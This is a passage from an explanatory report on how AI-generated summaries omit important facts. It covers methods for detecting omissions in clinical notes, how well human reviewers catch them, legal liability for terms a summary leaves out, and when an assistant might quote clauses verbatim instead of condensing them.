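In the third step, the judge answers questions such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" To see how much the list contributed, the team gave an ordinary judge the same kind of list but asked for one overall score. Paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. It reached 0.786 when the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact, so the list accounted for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

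The last step, flagging a note if any critical fact is absent, detected more omissions than flagging notes that contained a low share of the facts. Using the same verdicts, and with 2.1% of complete notes wrongly flagged in each case, the first method detected 20.6% of the notes with an omission and the second detected 7.6%. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes the share, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

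The optimizer had by itself produced a similar method, a prompt instructing the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. During the search, the judge couldn't follow this instruction because it could write only 1,024 tokens and couldn't reason first. The prompt worked when the team later allowed 12,000 tokens and extended reasoning. The judge then gave most complete notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the rule was to flag any note that scored lower.

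The table compares both methods with two of the original judges. The last two columns apply the measured rates to an imagined 1,000 notes, of which 150 have an omission.

| Method | Detection | False alarms | Notes with omissions caught | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the best paired discrimination | 8.3% | 6.5% | 12 of 150 | 55 of 850 |
| Judge that flagged the most notes | 42.3% | 32.1% | 63 of 150 | 273 of 850 |
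| Five-step pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 37 of 150 | 23 of 850 |
| Single prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 55 of 150 | 53 of 850 |

Both new methods missed most of the omissions. They did better on the critical ones, where the pipeline detected 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only three and seven flags on 112 complete notes.

The single prompt costs about 5 cents per call and the pipeline 45 cents per note, although the 36.9% comes from a majority vote over three calls. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it directly, while the single prompt returns only a score and the doctor has to search for the problem. But the pipeline is poor at detecting added or altered facts, since an invented diagnosis doesn't remove anything from the list, so it needs a second judge.

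The pipeline may have had an unfair advantage, because Fox and colleagues created the omissions by deleting facts from similar lists. They answer that a cruder method with different prompts, which also checked facts one by one, had equally good paired discrimination on the same notes. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict was whose, and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

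The method's first step would be riskier with contracts, because models that extract clauses often lose the conditions attached to them. If the list includes "the tenant may sublet to family" but leaves out the requirement for the landlord's consent, the judge won't check the summary for it.

### Facts that survive somewhere else

Neither method could detect an omission when the note stated the omitted fact elsewhere. Of the 57 such cases, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about the rate at which it flagged complete notes.

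In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind that the team built, the surviving statement was under a different heading. Suppose a lease summary says under "Subletting" that the tenant may sublet to family, and mentions on its last page that all subletting needs the landlord's written consent. A tenant who reads only the subletting section will get the rule wrong. Whether such cases count as omissions is debatable, since a careful reader could still find the fact. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, so that a fact in the wrong place counts as misplaced, but they haven't tested this.

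### Results on real scribe notes

Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes they had audited. The audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and no error in the other 174.

| Method | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with room to reason | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both rates rose sharply because the scribes' notes left out more facts throughout, while each test note lacked only one. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions, since the audit had rejected most suspected omissions under a strict rule. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt had a detection rate of 32.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A hospital therefore can't rely on the published cut-offs and would have to set its own, using notes that someone has already checked.

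The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had confirmed omissions, and in 34 of them it identified the same missing fact as the audit.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

A checker also has to decide which missing facts matter. Fox and colleagues gave a language model a written rubric for this decision. OmitEHR, a system Lin and colleagues built for hospital records, learns which facts matter from clinicians' past summaries.

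OmitEHR works in two steps. A small model, trained on 3,500 hospital stays, scores every sentence in the patient's record by how likely a clinician would be to include its content in a summary. A language model then takes the 100 highest-scoring sentences and checks whether the new AI summary covers each one. The result is

flagged sentences = TopK(record) ∩ {sentences with coverage 0}

TopK(record) means the K sentences with the highest salience scores; here K = 100. A sentence's coverage is 0 if the summary doesn't reflect it, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly, and 2 if the summary states the same fact. The symbol ∩ means that a sentence has to be in both groups.

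The expensive language model checks only 100 sentences, however long the record is. Checking a summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. It cost about six times as much to have a language model score the importance of every sentence.

The language-model version also worked less well than OmitEHR. In the review described earlier, the clinicians judged omissions found by both methods without knowing which method had found each one. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 3.3 omissions per summary for the language-model version, compared with 5.6 for OmitEHR. The average number confirmed by both clinicians was 0.7 for the language-model version and 2.8 for OmitEHR.

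OmitEHR may still miss many omissions. On 750 test stays, the top 100 sentences included 52% of those that the clinicians' own summaries reflected, so the second step never checked the rest. Stays averaged about 220 such sentences, so a limit of 100 was bound to exclude many. Hospital notes are repetitive, so the share of distinct facts that OmitEHR skips may be smaller.

A model that learns from past summaries probably learns to repeat some of their omissions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not capture everything important. Thousands of other summaries will outweigh one doctor's failure to mention an allergy, but if doctors at the hospital routinely leave out a kind of information, such as tests the family doctor has to arrange, the model will learn to leave it out too. In their review, the clinicians judged only the omissions that the two methods had flagged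 and didn't search the records for others, so the review wasn't designed to find such gaps.

The problem would be worse for leases. A model trained on summaries that a law firm wrote for landlords would learn to rank tenants' rights low. It would also rank an unusual exception low, because few past summaries would mention anything like it.

### Limiting the share of missed omissions

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, approach the problem statistically. A language model gives every source sentence one score for importance and another for how likely it is that the summary leaves it out. The software flags a sentence if both scores reach their thresholds. The team sets the thresholds on documents with known omissions so as to limit this quantity, averaged over documents:

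loss = omitted sentences that the software doesn't flag ÷ all omitted sentences

The target was an average loss of at most 15%, with 95% confidence. The software tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that flag the most, and stops at the first pair that fails. It then chooses the passing pair that gives reviewers the least to read. This takes at least 19 documents, because even with no misses, 18 would be too few for 95% confidence (0.85^18 ≈ 0.054, compared with 0.85^19 ≈ 0.046).

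The researchers had to set the thresholds together. When they set the importance threshold correctly and then added a coverage threshold without testing the combination, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%.

When applied properly, CARE kept the average loss between 2% and 10% in all five collections of medical documents. But in the three with the longest documents, it flagged 62% to 72% of the source. Rereading that much of a patient's record may save a reviewer little time over reading all of it. For radiology reports and consultations, it flagged 26% to 29%, which is much more practical.

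The guarantee also applies on average across documents, not to each one. CARE failed to flag at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents, depending on the collection. A tenant with the same guarantee could still miss the one condition that matters to her.

GPT-5's labels determine what counts as an omission. GPT-5 used a human-written summary as a guide to importance, so CARE can have some of the same gaps as OmitEHR. When two clinicians relabelled 15 of the consultations, the loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0%, above the 15% limit, by the other's.

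### Comparing words

A much cheaper method, EmbedKDECheck, doesn't use a language model at all. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, represent each word as a point in space, with words of similar meaning close together. They then estimate how densely the summary's words fill the area around each word of the source:

density at x = (1 ÷ n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ)

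Here x is a source word, x₁ to xₙ are the summary's words, and K is a bell-shaped curve that is highest when two words are close. The omission score of x is the lowest density at any summary word, divided by the density at x. The document's score is the highest score of any of its words. In the researchers' example, a report describes a patient who "underwent hepatectomy and showed no postoperative infection", and the summary mentions only surgery. Few summary words are close to "hepatectomy" or "infection", so both get high scores.

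On French medical reports, the method scored an F1 of 0.91 at distinguishing complete summaries from incomplete ones. GPT-4 scored 0.80 with either of two prompts, because it reported omissions in too many complete summaries. The method runs on an ordinary laptop, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data elsewhere.

However, the test was fairly easy. Oukelmoun and colleagues produced the incomplete summaries by deleting about half of each report's sentences before GPT-4 summarized it. They explain that smaller deletions often left no important omission. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would catch a summary that loses one condition. If a lease summary drops the "not" from the subletting clause but uses "not" elsewhere, the word still has a close neighbour and the score will hardly change. The method also doesn't measure importance, so a rare but trivial word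 can score as high as a lost diagnosis.

### What do human reviewers catch?

Companies often respond to concerns about omissions by saying that a person reviews every draft. The protection this gives depends on what material the reviewer has and what she is looking for.

Biro and colleagues tested doctors with AI-written drafts that contained planted errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

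That leaves only five to seven of the 20 physicians (25% to 35%) who corrected an error. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so they don't seem to share the judges' particular weakness with omissions. But with so few physicians and errors, the study could have missed a considerable difference. If five of 20 people catch an error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

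The physicians in this study didn't have the source document while reviewing the draft. A reviewer without the source can notice an omission only if she already knows the missing fact or senses that something is missing. A doctor checking a note right after the appointment may remember what the patient said, but a tenant reading a summary of a lease she has never opened has no memory of the lease to compare it with.

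Bedi and colleagues gave three clinicians both the source and the summary and asked them to highlight important content that the summary lacked. Working alone, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in about 11 minutes per document. Even a reviewer with the source, a clear task and some time may therefore miss about half of the omissions.

In other reviews, the same clinicians also saw CARE's flags. The flags and the clinicians' highlights together covered 79.0% of omissions, and the reviews took no longer. But that figure includes every flagged omission, even if the clinician did not act on it. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3%, compared with 50.4% without flags, and this increase could be due to chance. When software checked the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without flags. The study shows that flags can put more omissions in front of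 a reviewer, but not that they improve the final summary.

Reviewers may also change less when a draft reads well. In the NYU Langone editing study mentioned earlier, junior doctors changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, although more invented content remained in the AI versions (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*).

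The editors didn't know which summaries came from AI, so they can't have been deferring to a machine as such. This weakens one possible explanation, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Small told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The editors may instead have trusted fluent writing, or the AI drafts may have needed less work because they were more complete.

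Direct evidence of automation bias comes from a different task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review found no study that directly tested whether generative AI makes the bias stronger. Unlike a suggested rating, a summary also doesn't give the reviewer a single answer to accept or reject.

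Human review works much better for some errors than for others. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI documentation in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked them. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what is absent.

After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note. The links let a reader quickly check for invented or altered statements, but they do little for omissions, because a fact that isn't in the summary has no link. CARE instead flags sentences in the source, so a reviewer can see which important ones the summary may have left out.

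## Who bears the consequences in law when a summary leaves out a term?

All the terms of a signed document usually bind the signer, including any that her summary left out. This changes if the other party gave her the incomplete summary, and a company is generally responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Lawyers and doctors stay responsible for the work they sign, whoever drafted it. Courts have decided very few cases about AI omissions, so the best guides are older cases about unread small print and careless shop assistants. These cases come from several countries, and the rules differ in detail between them.

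### Signing without reading

In *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934), the buyer of a faulty slot machine had signed a contract with a small-print clause excluding every warranty. An English Divisional Court held her to it. Lord Justice Scrutton said that, unless there is fraud or misrepresentation, a signature binds the signer and it is "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not".

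The High Court of Australia explained the reasons for this rule in *Toll v Alphapharm* (2004). A company's representative had signed a carrier's credit application without reading the conditions on the back, although the form asked him to read them before signing. One condition excluded the carrier's liability. Two consignments of vaccine later became too cold to use while in the carrier's care. The lower courts awarded about A$683,000 for the loss, but the High Court reversed them. It reasoned that a person who signs a contract tells the other party either that he has read and approved the terms or that he is willing to be bound by them whatever they are. His private beliefs don't matter, because the other party can't see them.

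The same reasoning applies to a tenant who signs a lease after reading only an AI summary. The landlord sees her signature but cannot know that the summary left out the requirement to get his written consent.

It probably also covers AI agents that accept terms for their users. The law firm Cripps, in *Artificial acceptance*, argues that the user is bound by whatever terms the agent accepts if the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. Cripps considers this fair because sellers can't tell whether a customer is using AI. This is a law firm's opinion, not a ruling, but the High Court cites a Victorian case with similar facts. A cattle owner sent a drover who couldn't read to sign a contract with a railway company, and the court treated the owner as if he had signed it himself without reading it.

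The law offers a defence to some people who sign a document after someone has explained it badly. Connell, in *Not My Doctrine?*, describes *non est factum* ("not my deed"), which at first protected only blind and illiterate people who, without being careless, relied on another person's seriously flawed explanation. Courts keep the defence narrow to protect people who rely on signatures. A tenant who relied on a bad AI summary when she could have read the lease would struggle to show that she had been careful.

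### When the other side described the terms

The result can be different if the other party gave the incomplete description. In *Curtis v. Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* (1951), a customer took a wedding dress to be cleaned, and an assistant asked her to sign a "receipt". When she asked why, the assistant said the company would not accept liability for certain risks, including damage to the beads and sequins, but the document excluded liability for "any damage howsoever arising". The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal refused to let the company rely on the clause.

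The assistant had told a half-truth, in the sense used in the first section. What she said was true but incomplete, and nobody suggested that she meant to deceive. Lord Justice Denning held that a false impression was enough, even if a person created it innocently and by leaving something out.

The judges didn't fully agree on the consequences. Lord Justice Somervell thought the exclusion had never become part of the contract. Denning would still have let the company rely on it for damage to the beads and sequins, which was all the assistant had said it covered.

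Suppose a letting agent sends a tenant an AI summary stating that she may sublet to family, while the lease also requires the landlord's consent. *Curtis* would give her a good argument that the landlord can't hold the missing condition against her, and it would not help him that the software made the error rather than the agent. But *Curtis* concerned a clause that excluded liability, and a court might not extend it to every kind of term. She would not have this argument if she had made the same summary with her own AI assistant.

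A party who notices a mistake and says nothing can also lose out. In *Ajay Endeavors, Inc. et al v. DIVVYMED, LLC et al* (2023), the US District Court for the District of Delaware let investors pursue a claim that the defendant had watched them sign agreements he knew they had misunderstood. Under Delaware law, a party can't "sit idly by" in that situation. A tenant could therefore improve her position by sending the landlord her AI summary before signing and asking whether it is right. If he sees that the consent requirement is missing and doesn't mention it, she has a much better case than if he never saw the summary.

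### Losing a point by not answering

A party to an American lawsuit can lose a point by missing a deadline. Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one side may send the other a list of statements to admit or deny. According to the U.S. Code's *Rule 36. Requests for Admission* (2002), each statement counts as admitted unless the other side responds within 30 days, though the period can be shorter or longer. An admitted statement is "conclusively established" unless the court allows the party to withdraw or amend the admission (Legal Information Institute, 2018). The admission applies only to that lawsuit.

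Suppose a supplier sues a restaurant chain for $400,000, the price of freezers that the chain says arrived broken. The supplier sends 25 requests, and Request 17 asks the chain to admit that the freezers worked on delivery. The chain's lawyer has an AI system turn the requests into a checklist, but it leaves out Request 17 and lists only the other 24.

| Day | What happens | Status of Request 17 |
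|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier serves 25 requests | Open |
| 1 | The AI system produces a checklist of 24 | Open, but not on the checklist |
| 28 | The lawyer serves 24 denials | Unanswered |
| 30 | The deadline passes | Admitted |
| 45 | The supplier asks for judgment without a trial | The chain has conceded the main point |

The checklist left out only one of the 25 requests, or 4%, but the other 24 denials now help the chain very little. The chain's engineer may be ready to swear that the freezers were broken, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *In re Carney* (2001) that later testimony can't contradict an admission that the party never asked to withdraw. Such a loss need not be rare, since a system that drops 1% of requests at random would leave about 22% of 25-item checklists incomplete.

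In *Le v. The Cheesecake Factory* (2007), which didn't involve AI, the Fifth Circuit held the owners of a nail salon to an admission after they left out one answer. The owners had sued the restaurant for negligence over a ruptured drainpipe and missed the deadline for all of its requests for admission. They then asked the court to let them withdraw the resulting admissions and attached their answers, but skipped Request 10, which asked them to admit that the Houston Galleria's poor maintenance was the sole cause of the rupture. The restaurant pointed out the gap in March 2005, but the owners did nothing about it until August, two days before the period for gathering evidence ended.

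The Fifth Circuit thought the trial judge might have been wrong to reject the owners' first set of answers, since almost six months were left to gather evidence. The court didn't need to decide, because Request 10 was enough by itself to defeat the claim. But the owners had also produced no usable evidence of negligence and would have lost anyway, which makes the case a weaker warning.

A judge may allow a party to withdraw an admission that resulted from a missed answer if withdrawal would help the court decide the case on its merits and the other side can't show prejudice, meaning harm to its ability to argue its case. According to the Fifth Circuit, the judge can still refuse when both conditions are met.

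In the Tenth Circuit's *Bergemann v. United States of America* (1987), the government had answered none of 57 requests for admission and said it had never received them. The last one asked it to admit that the plaintiff had been the common-law wife of a man who died in an air collision. The trial judge left the question to a jury, which found there had been no marriage. The appeals court refused to give her a victory just because "the government didn't file a piece of paper". She had known all along that the defendants disputed the marriage, and having to prove a point at trial doesn't count as prejudice. The outcome was different in the Ninth Circuit's *Conlon v. USA* (2007), where a party tried to withdraw sweeping admissions on the eve of trial.

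The restaurant chain would therefore have a good chance of relief if its lawyer discovered the missing answer on day 35 and could show that the freezers were broken. The omission is hard to discover, though, because a lawyer who works from a 24-item checklist will see 24 answers and think the job is done. The D.C. Courts' *Rule 36. Requests for Admission* requires quoting each request in full. Copying every request above its answer would make the jump from 16 to 18 much easier to spot.

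### Summaries that the law requires

Under Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads by omission if he leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Hiding the information or presenting it unclearly also counts. The test takes into account limits of space and time and any steps the trader took to provide the information elsewhere, so a shop's short summary of its returns policy would be easier to defend if it linked clearly to the full policy. The directive regulates traders' dealings with consumers, so it gives a tenant no claim against her landlord over a summary she made herself.

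Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to provide a "concise, easily-accessible and machine-readable summary" of their terms in clear language (text reproduced by the compliance company Prighter in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The only content the article specifies is users' remedies and ways of seeking redress. *Recital 48*, an introductory passage that Prighter also reproduces, adds that the summary should identify the main elements of the terms, including how users can easily opt out of optional clauses.

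A platform could comply with this and still leave out a prohibition that matters to a particular user. Article 14 also doesn't settle what happens if the summary and the full terms conflict. It does require the same companies to publish the full terms in the official languages of every member state where they offer their services.

American health insurers have much less freedom over what to include. Federal regulations limit their Summary of Benefits and Coverage to four double-sided pages, in type no smaller than 12-point. Insurers must describe the benefits, what the patient pays, and the exceptions, reductions and limitations, and include worked examples, such as the cost of having a baby. They must also state that the document is only a summary and that the policy contains the governing terms, and say where the reader can get a copy of the policy.

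Requiring the summary to list exceptions directly addresses the kind of detail that AI summaries tend to omit. But the statement that the policy governs also protects the insurer. A patient whose treatment falls under an exclusion missing from the summary will find it harder to argue that the summary misled her, because it included an instruction to check the policy.

### Summaries as evidence

The Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended to December 2024, address incomplete documents in court in two ways (U.S. Congress, 2024).

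Under Rule 106, if one party introduces a statement or part of one, the other can require the introduction of anything else that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Suppose a lease lets the tenant sublet to family members, but the landlord shows the court only "The tenant shall not sublet the flat". The tenant could add the exception immediately, instead of waiting for her turn to present evidence. She could do so even if the landlord objected that it was hearsay, a statement from outside the courtroom that the rules would normally exclude.

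The rules also restrict when a summary can replace the original. Under Rule 1002, a party who wants to prove what a document contains normally has to produce the document, so an AI summary of one lease would not be enough. Rule 1006 makes an exception for material too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, such as 10,000 invoices. The party offering the summary has to make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order that party to produce them in court.

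The committee note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* states that judges may not tell the jury to disregard a qualifying summary as evidence, and that the summary may be all the jury ever sees of the records. The note therefore calls for giving the other side a fair opportunity to evaluate it. A judge may exclude a summary that doesn't accurately reflect the records, because of the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion. These rules rely on an opponent who has the originals and a strong reason to search them for omissions, and a tenant reading a summary at home has no such opponent.

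The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) discusses a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which may eventually add a further test for AI-written summaries. The rule's draft note would have judges examine such evidence before trial in essentially the same way as expert testimony. It isn't clear how the rule would apply to a summary under Rule 1006. If it did apply, a party would probably need to show that the tool was reliable, which would be difficult if nobody had measured how much it omits.

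### What a company's chatbot says

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, had to decide whether a company was responsible for its chatbot's account of a policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but couldn't get the refund.

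Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's answer. The link to the correct policy was no defence either, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another, or should have to check them against each other. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

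The airline also tried to rely on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but described those terms without providing the text. The tribunal rejected this defence because a party can't prove a contract's terms just by asserting them.

*Moffatt* has limited authority. Hedley (2024), a law professor, pointed out in an email that it was a low-level decision with fairly superficial analysis. The chatbot's answer was also wrong, not just incomplete. If the chatbot had given the same link and said that Air Canada offers reduced fares after a death in the family, but had left out when to apply, Moffatt might still have won, because the tribunal's test covers misleading statements as well as false ones. But the airline could have argued more convincingly that customers expect a one-sentence answer to leave out details and that the link was there to supply them.

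The customer must also have relied on the answer and lost something as a result. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price. The Volokh Conspiracy (2024), a legal blog, describes an American case in which a man named Smith alleged that a chatbot for the publishing platform Substack had assured him that the company would respond to emails and complaints. He had filed a criminal complaint and later closed it, and he sought compensation for wasted time, distress and the cost of a phone call. The court found that he had not alleged facts showing that he relied on the assurances to his detriment. Someone suing over an omission would similarly have to show what they would have done differently if they had known about the missing term.

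### Claims against the developer

A tenant who made the summary with a general-purpose assistant might try to recover her loss from the assistant's developer. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a similar attempt. The owner alleges that ChatGPT's guidance left her with confidentiality agreements that didn't protect her intellectual property. She accuses OpenAI of failing to warn customers that the advice was unreliable, misrepresenting what the model could do, breaking its contract, and violating two states' consumer laws. Her case concerns agreements that ChatGPT helped with, not a summary of someone else's contract, but a user who lost money over a missing clause could make much the same claims.

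The developer's terms of use may limit a user's claim against it over an omission. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) argue that AI companies can use such terms to shift legal risks and costs to users, and even to eliminate whole types of claim. Users seldom read these terms.

But these terms bind a user only if she agreed to them. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that in *Skaggs v. X.ai* a court declined to enforce the terms of xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. The notice about the terms on the sign-up screen was too inconspicuous, partly because it was far from the buttons users pressed. *L'Estrange* doesn't help a company in this position, since the user has not signed anything.

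### Lawyers and doctors

A professional who uses AI to summarize a document for a client is responsible for the result. Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics guidance on generative AI, gives the example of a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts. She doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has first read a smaller set herself and found the tool's summaries of those contracts accurate.

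The protection this gives depends on the size of the test. Even if a lawyer checks 20 randomly chosen contracts and finds no omissions, the true share of incomplete summaries could plausibly be as high as 14%, or almost 140 in a takeover involving 1,000 contracts. She could also overlook omissions in the sample, as clinicians often did when Bedi and colleagues tested them.

A lawyer's mistake doesn't release her client from the contract. If she misses the deadline to cancel a renewal because the summary omitted it, the other party can still hold the client to another year. The client may have a negligence claim against the lawyer, but he bears the loss until he wins it.

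A doctor signs a clinical note to vouch for the record, not to agree to terms. US federal rules require hospitals in the Medicare programme to keep complete records and to have the person responsible for the care authenticate each entry. In Britain, the General Medical Council requires doctors to keep clear and accurate records, which should usually include relevant findings, drugs prescribed and decisions made. Neither set of rules makes an exception for notes drafted by software, so a doctor who signs a note that omits the patient's aspirin allergy is responsible for the omission.

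Whether the doctor or the hospital has to pay compensation is a separate matter. The patient would normally have to prove that the doctor was careless and that the omission caused the harm. A second doctor who prescribed aspirin without asking about allergies might share the blame. There seems to be no published judgment on an omission by an ambient scribe, and such a case could be very hard to prove. If the hospital has deleted the recording, the patient has to convince a court that she mentioned an allergy that isn't in the note.

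## When should an assistant quote, warn or decline instead of condensing?

An assistant can condense a text freely when a missing term would do the reader little harm or the reader could easily correct the mistake. If a missing term would do significant harm, the assistant should quote the operative wording in the summary and name any part of the document it didn't cover. It should decline to summarize only if nearly every sentence binds the reader or it can't read the whole text, and even then it can offer an index or a guided reading. This is a judgement based on the omission rates and legal rules described above, not an experimental result.

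### Four responses to the same lease

Suppose a tenant uploads her lease and asks for a summary. The assistant has four options, which it can partly combine.

| Response | What the tenant receives | When it suits her |
|---|---|---|
| Condense freely | A few paragraphs in the assistant's own words | She is comparing flats |
| Condense and quote | The same paragraphs, with the subletting and notice clauses copied word for word | She is about to sign |
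| Condense and state what is missing | A summary, with a note that it leaves out the schedule of repairs | The schedule was in a separate file |
| Decline and help another way | An index of the clauses, or a walk through them one by one | She is in a dispute with the landlord |

The tenant's purpose is the best guide. If she is comparing six flats, a paragraph on each is enough, because she can still read the lease of the one she chooses. If she is about to sign, the summary may be the last thing she reads before she does. The assistant often can't tell which she is doing, but it can ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Here the inconvenience is small, because the tenant can answer "Are you about to sign this?" in a couple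 of seconds.

Mistakes that the reader can undo call for less care. A tenant who thinks the rent is due on the fifth instead of the first will get a reminder and perhaps a late fee, while one who misses the deadline for giving notice may owe another year's rent. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic likewise tells the model to consider how severe and how reversible a possible harm is (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

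The number of operative elements in a document also matters, because each one is something the summary could omit. An assistant that is reliable enough to summarize a landlord's two-line note may not be reliable enough to summarize a long lease.

An omission does less damage if the reader still has the source and the summary points to the right clause. But an AI agent that continues from a compacted history no longer has the user's original words, and a hospital may delete the recording behind a clinical note. In those cases, the system has to keep the exact wording, either in the summary or separately, such as when another program keeps a list of the user's constraints.

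Doctors missed at least half of the omissions in the two small studies described earlier, so a planned human review is a weaker reason to relax precautions than people might expect. A reviewer who has the source, enough time and a specific list of terms to look for should do better than one who just approves the draft.

### Putting a price on a lost deadline

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. A company's office manager asks for a summary of a software contract that she plans to cancel. The contract renews for another year, at $12,000, unless she gives notice by a certain date. Reading it herself would take an hour, worth $75. There is a 5% chance that the summary omits the deadline, and if it does, a 40% chance that she finds out in time anyway. The expected loss is

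0.05 × (1 − 0.40) × $12,000 = $360

The summary saves her $75 of reading time, so on average it leaves her $285 worse off than reading the contract would. Suppose the assistant instead quotes the renewal clause in full. Reading the quotation takes about a dollar's worth of her time, and the chance that the deadline is missing from the summary falls to 0.5%, because the assistant would have to overlook the whole clause. The table also includes a summary with a note that it doesn't cover renewal, on the generous assumption that the note doubles her chance of finding the deadline.

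| Approach | Deadline missing | She finds it anyway | Expected loss | Time saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole contract | 0% | – | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Summary alone | 5% | 40% | $360 | $75 | −$285 |
| Summary with a note on renewal | 5% | 80% | $120 | $73 | −$47 |
| Summary quoting the renewal clause | 0.5% | 40% | $36 | $74 | +$38 |

Copying one clause turns a loss into a small gain. The note helps a great deal but still leaves a loss. To break even, she would have to find the deadline about seven times in eight.

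With the other figures unchanged, the plain summary breaks even if the renewal costs $2,500, or if the chance of losing the deadline is about 1%. Below either threshold, quoting is unnecessary, as with a $200 subscription.

The result depends heavily on the 0.5%, because the assistant must find a clause before it can quote it. At the 1.1% rate of wrong "no related clause" answers that Liu and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the expected loss is $79, slightly more than the value of the time saved. Newer models may search better, but before relying on quotation, a company should measure how often its system finds the clauses that matter to the company.

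The table overstates the manager's reliability by assuming that she would never overlook the deadline. If she missed it 4% of the time when reading a long contract, the plain summary would do about as well as her own reading, after accounting for her time.

Expected costs are averages, which suit a company with 500 contracts better than a tenant with one lease. The company will gain on most summaries and lose on a few. The tenant can't spread the loss of a year's rent over hundreds of other leases, so she has reason to read more than expected costs alone would justify.

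### Copying the binding words

Quoting a single clause works if someone already knows which clause matters. Verbatim preservation extends the idea to every binding sentence in a document. It can work in four steps:

1. A language model goes through the document and copies out each sentence that creates a duty or a right, or that sets a condition, exception, amount or deadline. It records the clause number each time.
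2. An ordinary program searches the source for each copied sentence and rejects any that doesn't match it exactly, apart from spaces and line breaks.
3. The program marks the passages that the copied sentences came from. It sends everything still unmarked back to the model, a paragraph at a time, and asks whether the paragraph binds anyone.
4. The model paraphrases only what remains. The program inserts the copied sentences into the finished summary itself, so that the model has no opportunity to reword them.

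The exact search in step 2 catches any "not", "written" or "prior" that the model drops from a sentence. It requires no judgement about meaning or importance, so it avoids the weakness that Fox and colleagues found in LLM judges. It can't detect a sentence that the model never copied, so step 3 is needed. Asking whether a particular paragraph is binding gives the model something specific to examine, as fact-by-fact checking does.

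*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) describes something similar, though it was built to help AI systems follow written policies rather than summarize them. The system marks the passages that contain instructions and splits them into rules, each with one condition, one action and the original wording. It then compares rules on the same subject, merges duplicates and flags conflicts. Finally, it checks that the quoted words trace back to the policy and that every marked passage has produced at least one rule.

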